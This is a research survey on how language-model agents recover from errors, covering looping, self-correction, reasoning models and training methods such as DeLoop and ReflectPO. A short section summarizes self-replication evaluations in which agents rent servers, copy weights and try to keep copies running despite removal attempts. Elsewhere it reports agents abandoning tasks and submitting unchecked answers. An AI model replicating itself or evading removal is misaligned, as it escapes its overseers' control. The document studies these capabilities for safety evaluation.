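This problem may already be out of date. *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how a harness can keep assumptions that stop being true as models improve, and contrasts Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Drifting off course has lasted longer, and in a March 2026 post by Prithvi Rajasekaran, Anthropic reported that agents still tended to do this over time on more complex tasks. These are one company's accounts of its own models and products, so they show that the failures occur but not how often.

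### Tests of autonomous replication

Safety researchers also study long tasks to find out whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. The AI evaluation organization METR tested four early agents on 12 tasks related to this ability, and the agents completed only the easiest ones (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023).

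The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides the ability to self-replicate into 20 groups of tasks, covering how an agent might obtain money and computing power, copy a model's weights, install itself on new machines and stay there. The five models it tested could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running. Passing an identity check mainly takes skill and access, so recovering well from errors isn't enough. Keeping a copy running depends more on recovery, because the copy has to survive faults and attempts to remove it, but setting it up also takes skill.

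The benchmark's main score doesn't separate these causes. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but the score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts would score above 50%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Since a fresh attempt can make up for a failure to recover in an earlier one, the score is a fairly good measure of whether a model has the necessary skills, but a poor measure of whether it can rescue a single run that is going wrong.

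### How often people still step in

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that success rates for coding agents used by OpenAI's own researchers generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded.

The share of long tasks in which agents fail to recover could be higher or lower than half. Some researchers may have stepped in to supply a missing fact or change the request, rather than to correct a mistake, and some agents might have recovered by themselves if the researcher had waited. But the figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed because nobody stepped in and tasks that failed despite the help.

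## Whether reinforcement-trained reasoning models recover better

Reasoning models write at length before they answer or act, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake, and reinforcement learning can reward them for repairing it. Both are reasons to expect them to recover well, but a higher success rate doesn't prove that they do. If a model makes a serious error with probability e and recovers from it with probability r, then

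success rate = (1 − e) + e × r.

A model that makes a serious error in 40% of its tasks and never recovers succeeds 60% of the time. It could reach 80% by making half as many errors or by recovering from half of them. Finding out whether reasoning models recover better therefore requires separating the recovery rate from the error rate, which few studies do.

### Reviewing an answer without feedback

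Before reasoning models existed, developers often tried to improve a model's answer by asking it to check its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps when nothing outside the model indicates that the answer is wrong, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

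| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the correct answer as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

For the last column, the researchers stopped the reviews as soon as the answer was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even guessing improves the score. Each common-sense question has five options, so a model that got 75.8% right at first and then guessed among the remaining options would reach 87.9% after two more tries. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than that.

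Without the guide, accuracy fell because the models could not tell whether their answers were right. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a correct one with a wrong one more often than the reverse. When Llama 2 reviewed its answers once, its math accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58.0% with another. GPT-4 Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points on 200 math questions, which could be due to chance.

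This result applies more directly to silent errors, such as the shell command that changed the shop's shipping rule, than to reported ones. It has little bearing on an agent whose edit fails with a "no match" message, because the agent can already see from the message that something went wrong.

### Reflection after a first answer

Reasoning models check their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. They defined a reflection as the text between one of these answers and the next.

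Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure makes recovery look rarer than it is, because a reflection that follows a correct answer has nothing to repair. Another experiment in the same paper gives a fairer estimate. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy across five tests dropped from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue thus corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the problems it would otherwise have got wrong. The share was about half on the easiest test (3.0 of 5.6 percentage points) and about a seventh on a set of olympiad problems (3.3 of 23.1). These shares are approximate because a small detector model located the first answer, but they match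 the pattern in the Wikipedia games, where models often recovered on easy tasks and rarely on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which is the most direct test of what that training adds:

| Model | Gain from better first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

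In terms of the formula, training mostly lowered e. It may also have raised r a little, since reflection contributed slightly more than before even though the models had fewer wrong first answers to repair.

Training models on examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions in which a reflection had fixed a wrong answer, from none to all. In every version, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a correct one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. The models in this comparison were not trained with methods like SCoRe, which reward the correction itself.

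### Mistakes in the middle of the reasoning

Kang and colleagues count a correction made before the model reaches any answer, such as restoring a minus sign dropped two lines earlier, as part of the first try. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from models getting better at such corrections.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at the whole of the written reasoning. They compared small reasoning models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to ordinary instruction-following models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o labeled flaws and other features in 15,282 responses. The recovery rate in their study is the share of flawed responses that still end with the correct answer:

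| Test | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The reasoning models' recovery rate was more than twice as high on three tests, about the same on two, and much lower on the last. But this rate includes responses in which the model never repaired anything. Skipping necessary steps and reaching the correct answer through wrong reasoning both count as flaws, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. On LogiQA2, the instruction-following models took more shortcuts, which often led to the correct answer.

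Comparing several answers to the same question gives better evidence. Nyandwi and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 math problems eight times. When the reasoning version corrected itself, its accuracy was 27 points higher than when it answered the same question without correcting itself. For the instruction-following version, the difference was 8 points. The reasoning version's corrections therefore seem more useful, although it could also be more likely to correct itself in attempts that were already going well.

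Much of this self-correction seems to come from imitating training examples. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the other. Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly, if it shaped the models that wrote the examples.

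In written reasoning, reasoning models seem to fix more of their mistakes than other models do before stating an answer, but they rarely change the answer afterwards. The evidence that reinforcement learning in particular improves recovery is weak.

### From GPT-4 to o1

Agents get feedback from their environment, so they could improve at recovery even if models remain poor at judging a finished answer. METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed runs by an agent using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1, OpenAI's first line of reasoning models. They assigned each run to a single category:

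| Category | What the agent did | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made a plan that could not work, or chose tools that did not suit it | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | Made a mistake at a crucial step that caused the run to fail | 6 | 7 |
| Premature task abandonment | Gave up midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing something that made no progress, without trying another approach | 12 | 2 |
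| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.24% for a split at least as uneven as 12 and 2 if both agents' failures were equally likely to involve repeated actions. Multiplying by five to account for the five categories raises this to 1.2%.

The rise in abandonment is less certain, with a corresponding figure of about 7% before any such adjustment. It is also partly arithmetic, because each failed run has exactly one label, so when one category's share shrinks, the combined share of the others must grow. Among the runs that did not fail through repetition, abandonment accounts for 8 of 19 with GPT-4 (42%) and 16 of 30 with o1 (53%), much less than a doubling.

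Kwa and colleagues note that o1 solved more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. This could explain why o1 gave up more often. It probably doesn't explain why o1 repeated itself less, because models in the Wikipedia games looped far more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The harness is a more serious problem for the comparison. GPT-4's harness prompted it for one command at a time and executed that command. In o1's harness, the model wrote a plan and then proposed six actions, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. The model scored each proposal twice, and the harness executed the one with the highest average. To repeat a failed command, o1 had to rate it above five other proposals, and the harness had requested three of the six specifically to get different ideas.

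METR gave o1 this harness because the model seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from the environment. That makes it hard to attribute the whole drop in repeated actions to o1's reasoning. The drop may be real for the combination of model and harness but much smaller for the model alone.

Contractors who read METR's transcripts noticed better recovery starting with GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning before it acts. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and never managed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without long reasoning, made several bad edits to a file and then successfully rewrote the whole file. The contractors read only groups of tasks in which newer models had done much better, so their examples probably overstate the general improvement. The examples still suggest that something other than long reasoning helped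 agents change course.

Some of the newer agents' recoveries were inefficient. When a file had an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another in Python instead of running the standard command that identifies a file's type. This would not count as repeating a failed action, but it resembles guessing at the indentation in `cart.py`.

### Taking over a failed run

Agents' ability to recover is easier to compare when they all start from similar failures. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini first attempted command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Stronger models then took over the failed runs, starting with the files and settings those runs had left behind.

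The five stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when they took over. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because the ones GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average. If GPT-4o mini had solved a tenth of the tasks, and the stronger models always solved those too, they would average only about 18% on the rest, even from a clean start.

Letta also varied what the new agent could see:

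- With only the altered files and settings, agents did worse than from a clean start.
- With a summary of the earlier actions as well, they did worse again.
- With the full list of earlier actions, they did worst of all.

Task selection can't explain the differences between these three settings. The record seems to have misled the agents more than it helped them find out what had gone wrong. Letta sells software for managing an agent's context, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

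The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third when taking over from another model. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but ranked first in recovery. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, had the lowest clean-start score of the five but recovered clearly better than GPT-4.1, which does not write long reasoning. This is the best evidence here that reasoning models have a particular advantage at recovery. But it rests on five models that differ in many other ways, and all of them were repairing another model's mistakes.

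*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether six agents that operate ordinary computer programs could repair their own errors. Each agent resumed from states in its own failed runs, some number of steps after the original error, with no warning that anything was wrong. Kimi K3 performs well from a clean start, solving 66.9% of tasks on another benchmark in at least one of three attempts, but it recognized only 7.8% to 18.5% of its own earlier errors.

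Most runs in which an agent recognized the error still failed, because the agent left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. Repair was also harder once the screenshot showing the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's context and the agent had to work backward from the consequences.

The test starts from runs the agent had already failed, so it leaves out errors the agent would normally notice and fix. It measures how well agents handle the mistakes they missed, and even a current model handles these badly.

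### Errors in ordinary coding runs

Counts from ordinary runs look much better. In Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), a language model labeled about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Multiplying the number of errors per task by the share left unrepaired gives the last column:

| Runs | Errors per task | Errors recovered | Unrecovered errors per task |
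|---|---|---|---|
| All successful runs | 2.09 | 95.0% | 0.10 |
| All failed runs | 2.71 | 73.5% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates successful runs from failed ones. The successful runs contained almost as many errors as the failed ones. But runs often fail because the agent can't repair an error, so failed runs were bound to have lower recovery rates. The labels are also questionable. 42.0% of Nemotron 3 Nano's errors are labeled fatal and 70.2% are labeled recovered, so at least 12% must have both labels.

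Recovery rates varied widely by type of error. Agents recovered from 85% of mistakes in typing commands or choosing command options, which made up 37% of all errors, but from only 35% of network errors, many of which they had no means of fixing. Qwen 3 Coder had a recovery rate of 83.5% even though it does not write long reasoning before it acts, so a model can evidently learn to recover from most command-line errors without such reasoning.

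Differences in feedback may partly explain the gap between these rates and Kimi K3's. A mistyped command usually produces an error message that shows how to fix it, while the computer-use agents started from a faulty state with no error message.

Agents with a high recovery rate can still fail many tasks, because a run may contain several errors. In 727 runs with errors, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was no better than no recovery, perhaps because one remaining error is enough to spoil the result.

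Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later ones in the same run. Duan and colleagues looked at pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the earlier one. It also recovered from the later one in 56.8% of these pairs, and in 76.0% of those where both errors were of the same type. The agent may have reused what worked the first time, but some types of error are also easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern.

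### The same model with reasoning on and off

Most frontier models now reason before they act, so models that don't are usually older or weaker, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Some developers allow a fairer comparison by releasing a model both with and without reasoning, or by letting users turn its reasoning off.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used three such pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on and off, a matched pair from DeepSeek, and another from Qwen. The agents worked on 24 tasks involving simulated services such as travel booking, stock trading and a file system. In most runs, Kraishan's software introduced one fault, which was either a timeout, an unavailable tool, a parameter rejected as if its name had changed, or a plausible but wrong value returned by a tool.

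All six models noticed faults far more often when they produced an error message than when they produced a wrong value. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had introduced no fault, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own.

In the matched pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, but their next action differed from the failed one 10.4 points more often. There was no detectable difference in recovery.

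It would be surprising if reasoning made agents less observant yet more willing to change course, and the way Kraishan measured these behaviors may partly explain the result. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault from what the agent said next, but an agent might notice a problem and act on it without mentioning it. Any change of tool or arguments counted as a new plan, even if the agent had accepted a wrong value and moved on to the next part of the task. After a timeout, however, repeating the same call was sensible and would have worked. Changing the next action therefore doesn't always mean better recovery.

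The recovery measure is also imprecise. An agent counted as recovered if it left the simulated service in exactly the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same model matched only 63.3% of the time. With this much random variation and only 24 tasks, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for reasoning.

Kraishan limited reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which could be too little. *Sanzaru* (2026) shows how much such a limit can matter. In this game, teams of agents with different information have to defuse a bomb together. All the agents used Qwen 3.8 Flash, and each setting covered 216 games:

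| Reasoning | Success rate | Games in which the team never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 71 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 36 |
| No limit | 59.7% | 51 |

With the limit, fewer teams ran out of time (41 instead of 75), but slightly more failed through a wrong action (109 instead of 97). Without the limit, 87 games failed, and in 51 of those the team never acted, so at most 36 failed through a wrong action. Unlimited reasoning greatly reduced the number of fatal mistakes. Teams had no chance to recover from such a mistake, so the large gain in success comes from a lower e and is not evidence about r.

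The 51 teams that never acted also show a drawback of reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar problems in individual runs in which an agent did worse with reasoning turned on. In one, the agent reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another, it did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong, and never used the code tool that the version without reasoning had used correctly. These runs resemble METR's category of premature abandonment, although a few examples can't show how common the problem is.

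Giving up right after an error seems to be fairly rare. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents responded to their first failed tool call by trying the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and ended the run in under 12%. Agents that had failed a task could often recover once the researchers told them what was wrong with the tools, which suggests that many could make the repair but had not found the cause. More reasoning helps an agent find the cause only if it already has evidence that points to it. Otherwise, the agent has to run another command or open another file.

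How much an agent reasons is also a poor guide to how well it performs. Across ten models solving interactive visual puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), those that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less. GPT-6 Astra performed best and averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and succeeded 32.0% of the time. Stronger models spent a larger share of their reasoning on the hard puzzles.

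The tasks a model trained on during reinforcement learning may matter more. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested recovery in agents that operate phone apps, again comparing matched versions with and without reasoning. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning on general problems did not reliably improve recovery. GUI-Owl and GPT-5.6 Terra, which the paper describes as trained with reinforcement learning on graphical interfaces, consistently recovered better with reasoning. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the training tasks caused the difference.

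It does fit the rest of the evidence on tool use. Agents had already become less likely to repeat a failed action before long reasoning was common, and Qwen 3 Coder recovers from most command-line errors without long reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, still looped in about a third of its longer CodeGym runs, even with its full history available. Long reasoning helps agents avoid some mistakes, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them generally better at recovering from the ones they make. Reinforcement learning looks more promising when the model is trained in the kind of environment where it will have to recover.

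## Training and software that help agents recover

Developers can train a model to choose better actions after a mistake, or build software that limits the damage when the model chooses badly. Kang and colleagues trained models on mathematical examples of mistakes followed by repairs, but the models got no better at repairing their own answers.

### Rewarding the correction

SCoRe, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, addresses the same problem. A model that imitates recorded corrections learns to fix the mistakes in the recordings, which may differ from its own. It can also learn to submit almost the same answer twice, because changing little is safe when the first answer was good.

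SCoRe instead has the model write both attempts and trains it by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt but keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't earn the reward just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. The method improved second attempts in mathematics and programming, though the model had no tools and revised each answer only once.

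S2R, from 2025, uses a small set of examples to teach a model to check and correct its work, then strengthens both habits with reinforcement learning. Agent-R, from the same year, teaches agents to correct themselves. It compares runs of the same task, uses their final rewards to tell good runs from bad ones, and splices a failed run onto a better one at the point where the two diverge. The agent then trains on the combined run, in which it goes wrong and recovers.

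### Turning a loop into a training example

All three methods need some way to judge whether an answer or a run was good. A program can detect loops without that judgment, using only the calls and results. Chen and colleagues used this to build DeLoop, the preference training that pairs each looping action with a later action from the same run.

For a looping action at step t, the preferred action is the one at step

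t′ = min{u > t : sᵤ = 0 and κ(aᵤ) ≠ κ(aₜ)}.

The preferred action is the first later step that is neither a looping action nor the same call as the rejected one. Without the second condition, the two actions could be identical, because the same call may return something new later in the run. In the server example, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred one is the call that marks the server as visited. If the agent never leaves the loop, the method makes no pair from it. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% come from failed runs, which a method that imitates only successes would discard.

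Training then minimizes

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here x is the history before the looping action, y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the looping one. π denotes the probabilities assigned by the model in training, and π₀ those assigned by the frozen original. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Chen and colleagues set β to 0.05.

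At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. During training, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The bracket is then −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9, and the loss at these averages is about 0.01. Most of the increase in the bracket came from the model learning to avoid the looping action.

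This may be why imitation works less well here. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. In another version, they kept the pairs but added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred action. The preferred action's log-probability rose to −3.1, but the looping action's also rose, from −40.4 to −28.7, and the loop rate was 27.0%. Both actions are tool calls written for the same situation, so making one more likely probably makes the other more likely too.

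The preferred action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random action from the run's own history, the loop rate was 41.9%, compared with 5.7% for the original pairs in the same analysis.

### Fewer loops without more success

DeLoop sharply reduced loops in all five models that Chen and colleagues trained on their own pairs. These are the results on CodeGym with summarization:

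| Model | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after | Steps per task before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

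The 0.8-point gain for Qwen3-8B is too small to mean anything. Versions trained on between 1,000 and 9,400 pairs had success rates from 22.2% to 26.4%, with no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues tested what this model does instead of looping. They stopped runs at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, then recorded each model's next action. The trained model repeated the looping action at 6.0% of these points, compared with 15.6% for the untrained model. But it chose the recorded loop-breaking action no more often than the untrained model did (19.2% against 20.8%). It submitted a final answer at 24.0% of the points, up from 3.6%.

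Training therefore replaced some loops with early endings. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0. The ten extra steps did not raise the success rate, so ending early did no harm here, even though it looks like giving up too soon.

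Chen and colleagues prove that some agents can loop less only by taking fewer actions. Suppose an agent can't fully tell new actions from old ones after compression, so each action has at least a probability δ of being a loop. If the agent averages no more than ε looping actions per task, it can take at most ε/δ actions. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the limit is two actions. A loop rate near zero may therefore come from an agent that does almost nothing. When the researchers raised the learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in 0.7% of runs but took only 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

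The model also repeated itself less while it was still working, so quitting doesn't explain the whole improvement. In steps six to ten of a run, the share of actions that looped fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Summarization had lowered the success rates of the 14B and 32B models by roughly nine points, and DeLoop recovered most of that loss. When the harness kept the full history, DeLoop also raised the 32B model's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3%. Larger models may have better alternatives to try once they stop repeating themselves.

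But size may not be the only reason. When Qwen3-14B trained on the 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, but its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below where it started. Its gain came from training on 2,331 pairs of its own. Training Qwen3-8B on those pairs gave a loop rate of 35.0% and a success rate of 28.7%. The two sets differ in both source and number, so we can't tell whether the larger model's recoveries are better examples or whether 8,000 pairs are simply too many.

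DeLoop-Mix, a version with 4,635 extra pairs from household and command-line tasks, raised Qwen3-8B's success on CodeGym to 30.3% and reduced its loop rate to 10.1%. But success rose about as much in two tests where looping didn't fall. Training on the extra pairs alone gave a success rate of 31.3% and a loop rate of 55.3%, and raising the temperature to 0.7 without training gave 29.3% and 63.3%. The drop in looping therefore may not explain DeLoop-Mix's gain in success.

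### Transfer to other tasks

Chen and colleagues also ran DeLoop-Mix in four other settings:

| Environment | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL (the same chores in another harness) | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld (simulated personal apps) | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

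The training pairs included ALFWorld games in both harnesses, though not the games used in the test. AppWorld and ScienceWorld were entirely new to the model, which looped less in them but also solved slightly fewer tasks. In ScienceWorld it still looped in more than four fifths of its runs. Success rates there were so low to begin with that it is hard to tell from them whether fewer loops would help a competent agent.

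Transfer worked better in some other tests. On 830 web-research questions, DeLoop-Mix reduced the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% without changing accuracy. Qwen3-32B, trained only on CodeGym pairs, solved 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks, up from 33.6%, even though its loop rate fell only from 64.9% to 54.5%.

The training also discourages some calls the agent should make. At the 80 points where trying a call again made sense, Qwen3-8B repeated it in 51.7% of samples before training and 36.1% afterward. In another test, the history included a note that the agent had proposed an action but not executed it. The untrained model then took the action in 73.9% of samples, and the trained model in 41.0%. The trained model seems to treat some plans as if it had already carried them out, so an agent using it could skip a necessary step because its notes mention that step.

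### Penalizing old information

An agent that tries four spaces, then six, then eight never repeats a call exactly, so DeLoop has nothing to learn from. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, look only at the observation. Their reward is

reward = task reward − γ if the observation has already appeared in the run.

They set γ to one fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeated observations cancel half of that reward, ignoring any discount for later steps. They give no bonus for new observations, since a bonus would let an agent score well by wandering around and looking at irrelevant things.

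In ALFWorld, every invalid action returns "Nothing happens." The penalty applies to each one after the first, even if the agent tries a different invalid action each time. The same rule would cover the guesses at indentation, since each returns the same "no match" message. But it would also penalize an agent for rerunning the tests after an edit that didn't work, even though the agent should rerun them.

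To measure the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical reinforcement learning, except that only one had the penalty. After 100 rounds, they tested both on household tasks in familiar and unfamiliar scenes:

| Measure | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | Unfamiliar, no penalty | Unfamiliar, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
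| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with an old observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Invalid actions followed by a valid one | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The last row is close to a measure of recovery, and it improved along with success. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of models from different developers, although each version was trained only once.

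With longer training, the penalized agent solved 94.5% of tasks in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 82.8% for an agent trained with GiGPO, a competing reinforcement-learning method. But it followed an invalid action with a valid one only 64.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the GiGPO agent. These rates are based on few invalid actions, with only about 50 by the penalized agent in 128 runs. Still, its advantage came from wasting fewer steps, not from recovering more reliably after an invalid action.

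On WebShop, a simulated online store, the two methods had similar shares of repetitive steps (40.8% and 43.3%). Fewer repeats therefore can't explain much of the gap between the penalized agent's 78.3% success rate and the 65.0% reported in GiGPO's original publication.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on CodeGym, applying it only to looping actions. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 15.0%, while its success rate stayed at 24.7%. A penalty given once per run, instead of at each looping step, left the loop rate at 47.3%. This once-per-run penalty gave the model much less information about which action was the problem.

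### Practicing repairs with a hint

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) train agents directly to recover from errors. Before training, they measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled the errors in each run and marked whether the agent later repaired them. About 84% of the runs contained an error, and the agent repaired 18.7% of its erroneous steps. On τ²-Bench, it repaired every error in only 3.4% of the runs that contained errors.

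One training method runs the model several times on each task and looks for points where identical histories lead to different actions and different final rewards. A stronger model compares a run that ended badly with another that did at least as well, then writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software restores the environment to a saved point after the questionable decision, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue. The stronger model also writes hints for loops, based on the repeated part of the run.

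The software removes the hint from the record before updating the weights, so the model learns to take the repairing actions without being told that anything is wrong.

Each repaired run gets a score based on how much better it did than the original:

A = (r_new − r_old)/s, limited to the range from −1 to 1,

where s measures how much the effects of individual decisions vary in that round of training. Suppose s is 0.5. If the hint turns a failure with reward 0 into a success with reward 1, the ratio is 2 and A is 1. If both runs fail with reward 0, A is 0 and the attempt doesn't encourage anything the agent did. Every action after the hint gets the same score, so a useless step in a successful repair gets as much credit as the decisive one.

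Li and Cai's method raised Qwen3-8B's combined score on the two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning with Reinforce++. Recovery improved much less. Ordinary training reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate nearly unchanged. With Li and Cai's method, the share of repaired steps was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and the model still leaves most of its errors unrepaired.

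The comparison may understate what the model learned. If training prevents the easy errors, those that remain are harder to repair, and the recovery rate can stay low even as the model improves. But much of the gain in benchmark score came from assigning credit more precisely, not from practicing repairs. A version that used the tree of runs for this, without any hints, scored 43.2, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement over Reinforce++. Hints from comparing runs raised the score to 45.3, and adding hints from loops raised it to 45.4.

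### Detectors and retry rules

Software around the model can detect when an agent is stuck, without any training. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck once it takes the same action four times in a row and gets the same result each time. The rule takes little compute and rarely mistakes ordinary work for a loop, but it misses repetition interrupted by other actions. In the server example, the agent made the same search three times but never more than twice in a row, so the rule would not have flagged it.

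A harness also has to distinguish a stuck agent from an unreliable service. It can do this by sorting errors into Woo and colleagues' four kinds before the loop detector runs. The harness can then retry a harmless call after a timeout without using one of the model's turns, and send back to the model only the errors that need a different action. Without such rules, the detector counts four failed connections the same way as four failed edits.

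### Why a blocker doesn't teach the agent anything

A blocker refuses repeated calls instead of just flagging them. The one that Chen and colleagues tested hardly changed how often Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already executed, while DeLoop changed it a great deal:

| Setup | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Proposed repeats per task | Tokens per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 69.8% | 5.29 | 23,900 | 25.1% |
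| Blocker | 71.3% | 4.77 | 24,900 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop | 13.6% | 0.38 | 12,700 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop and blocker | 13.7% | 0.25 | 12,800 | 27.7% |

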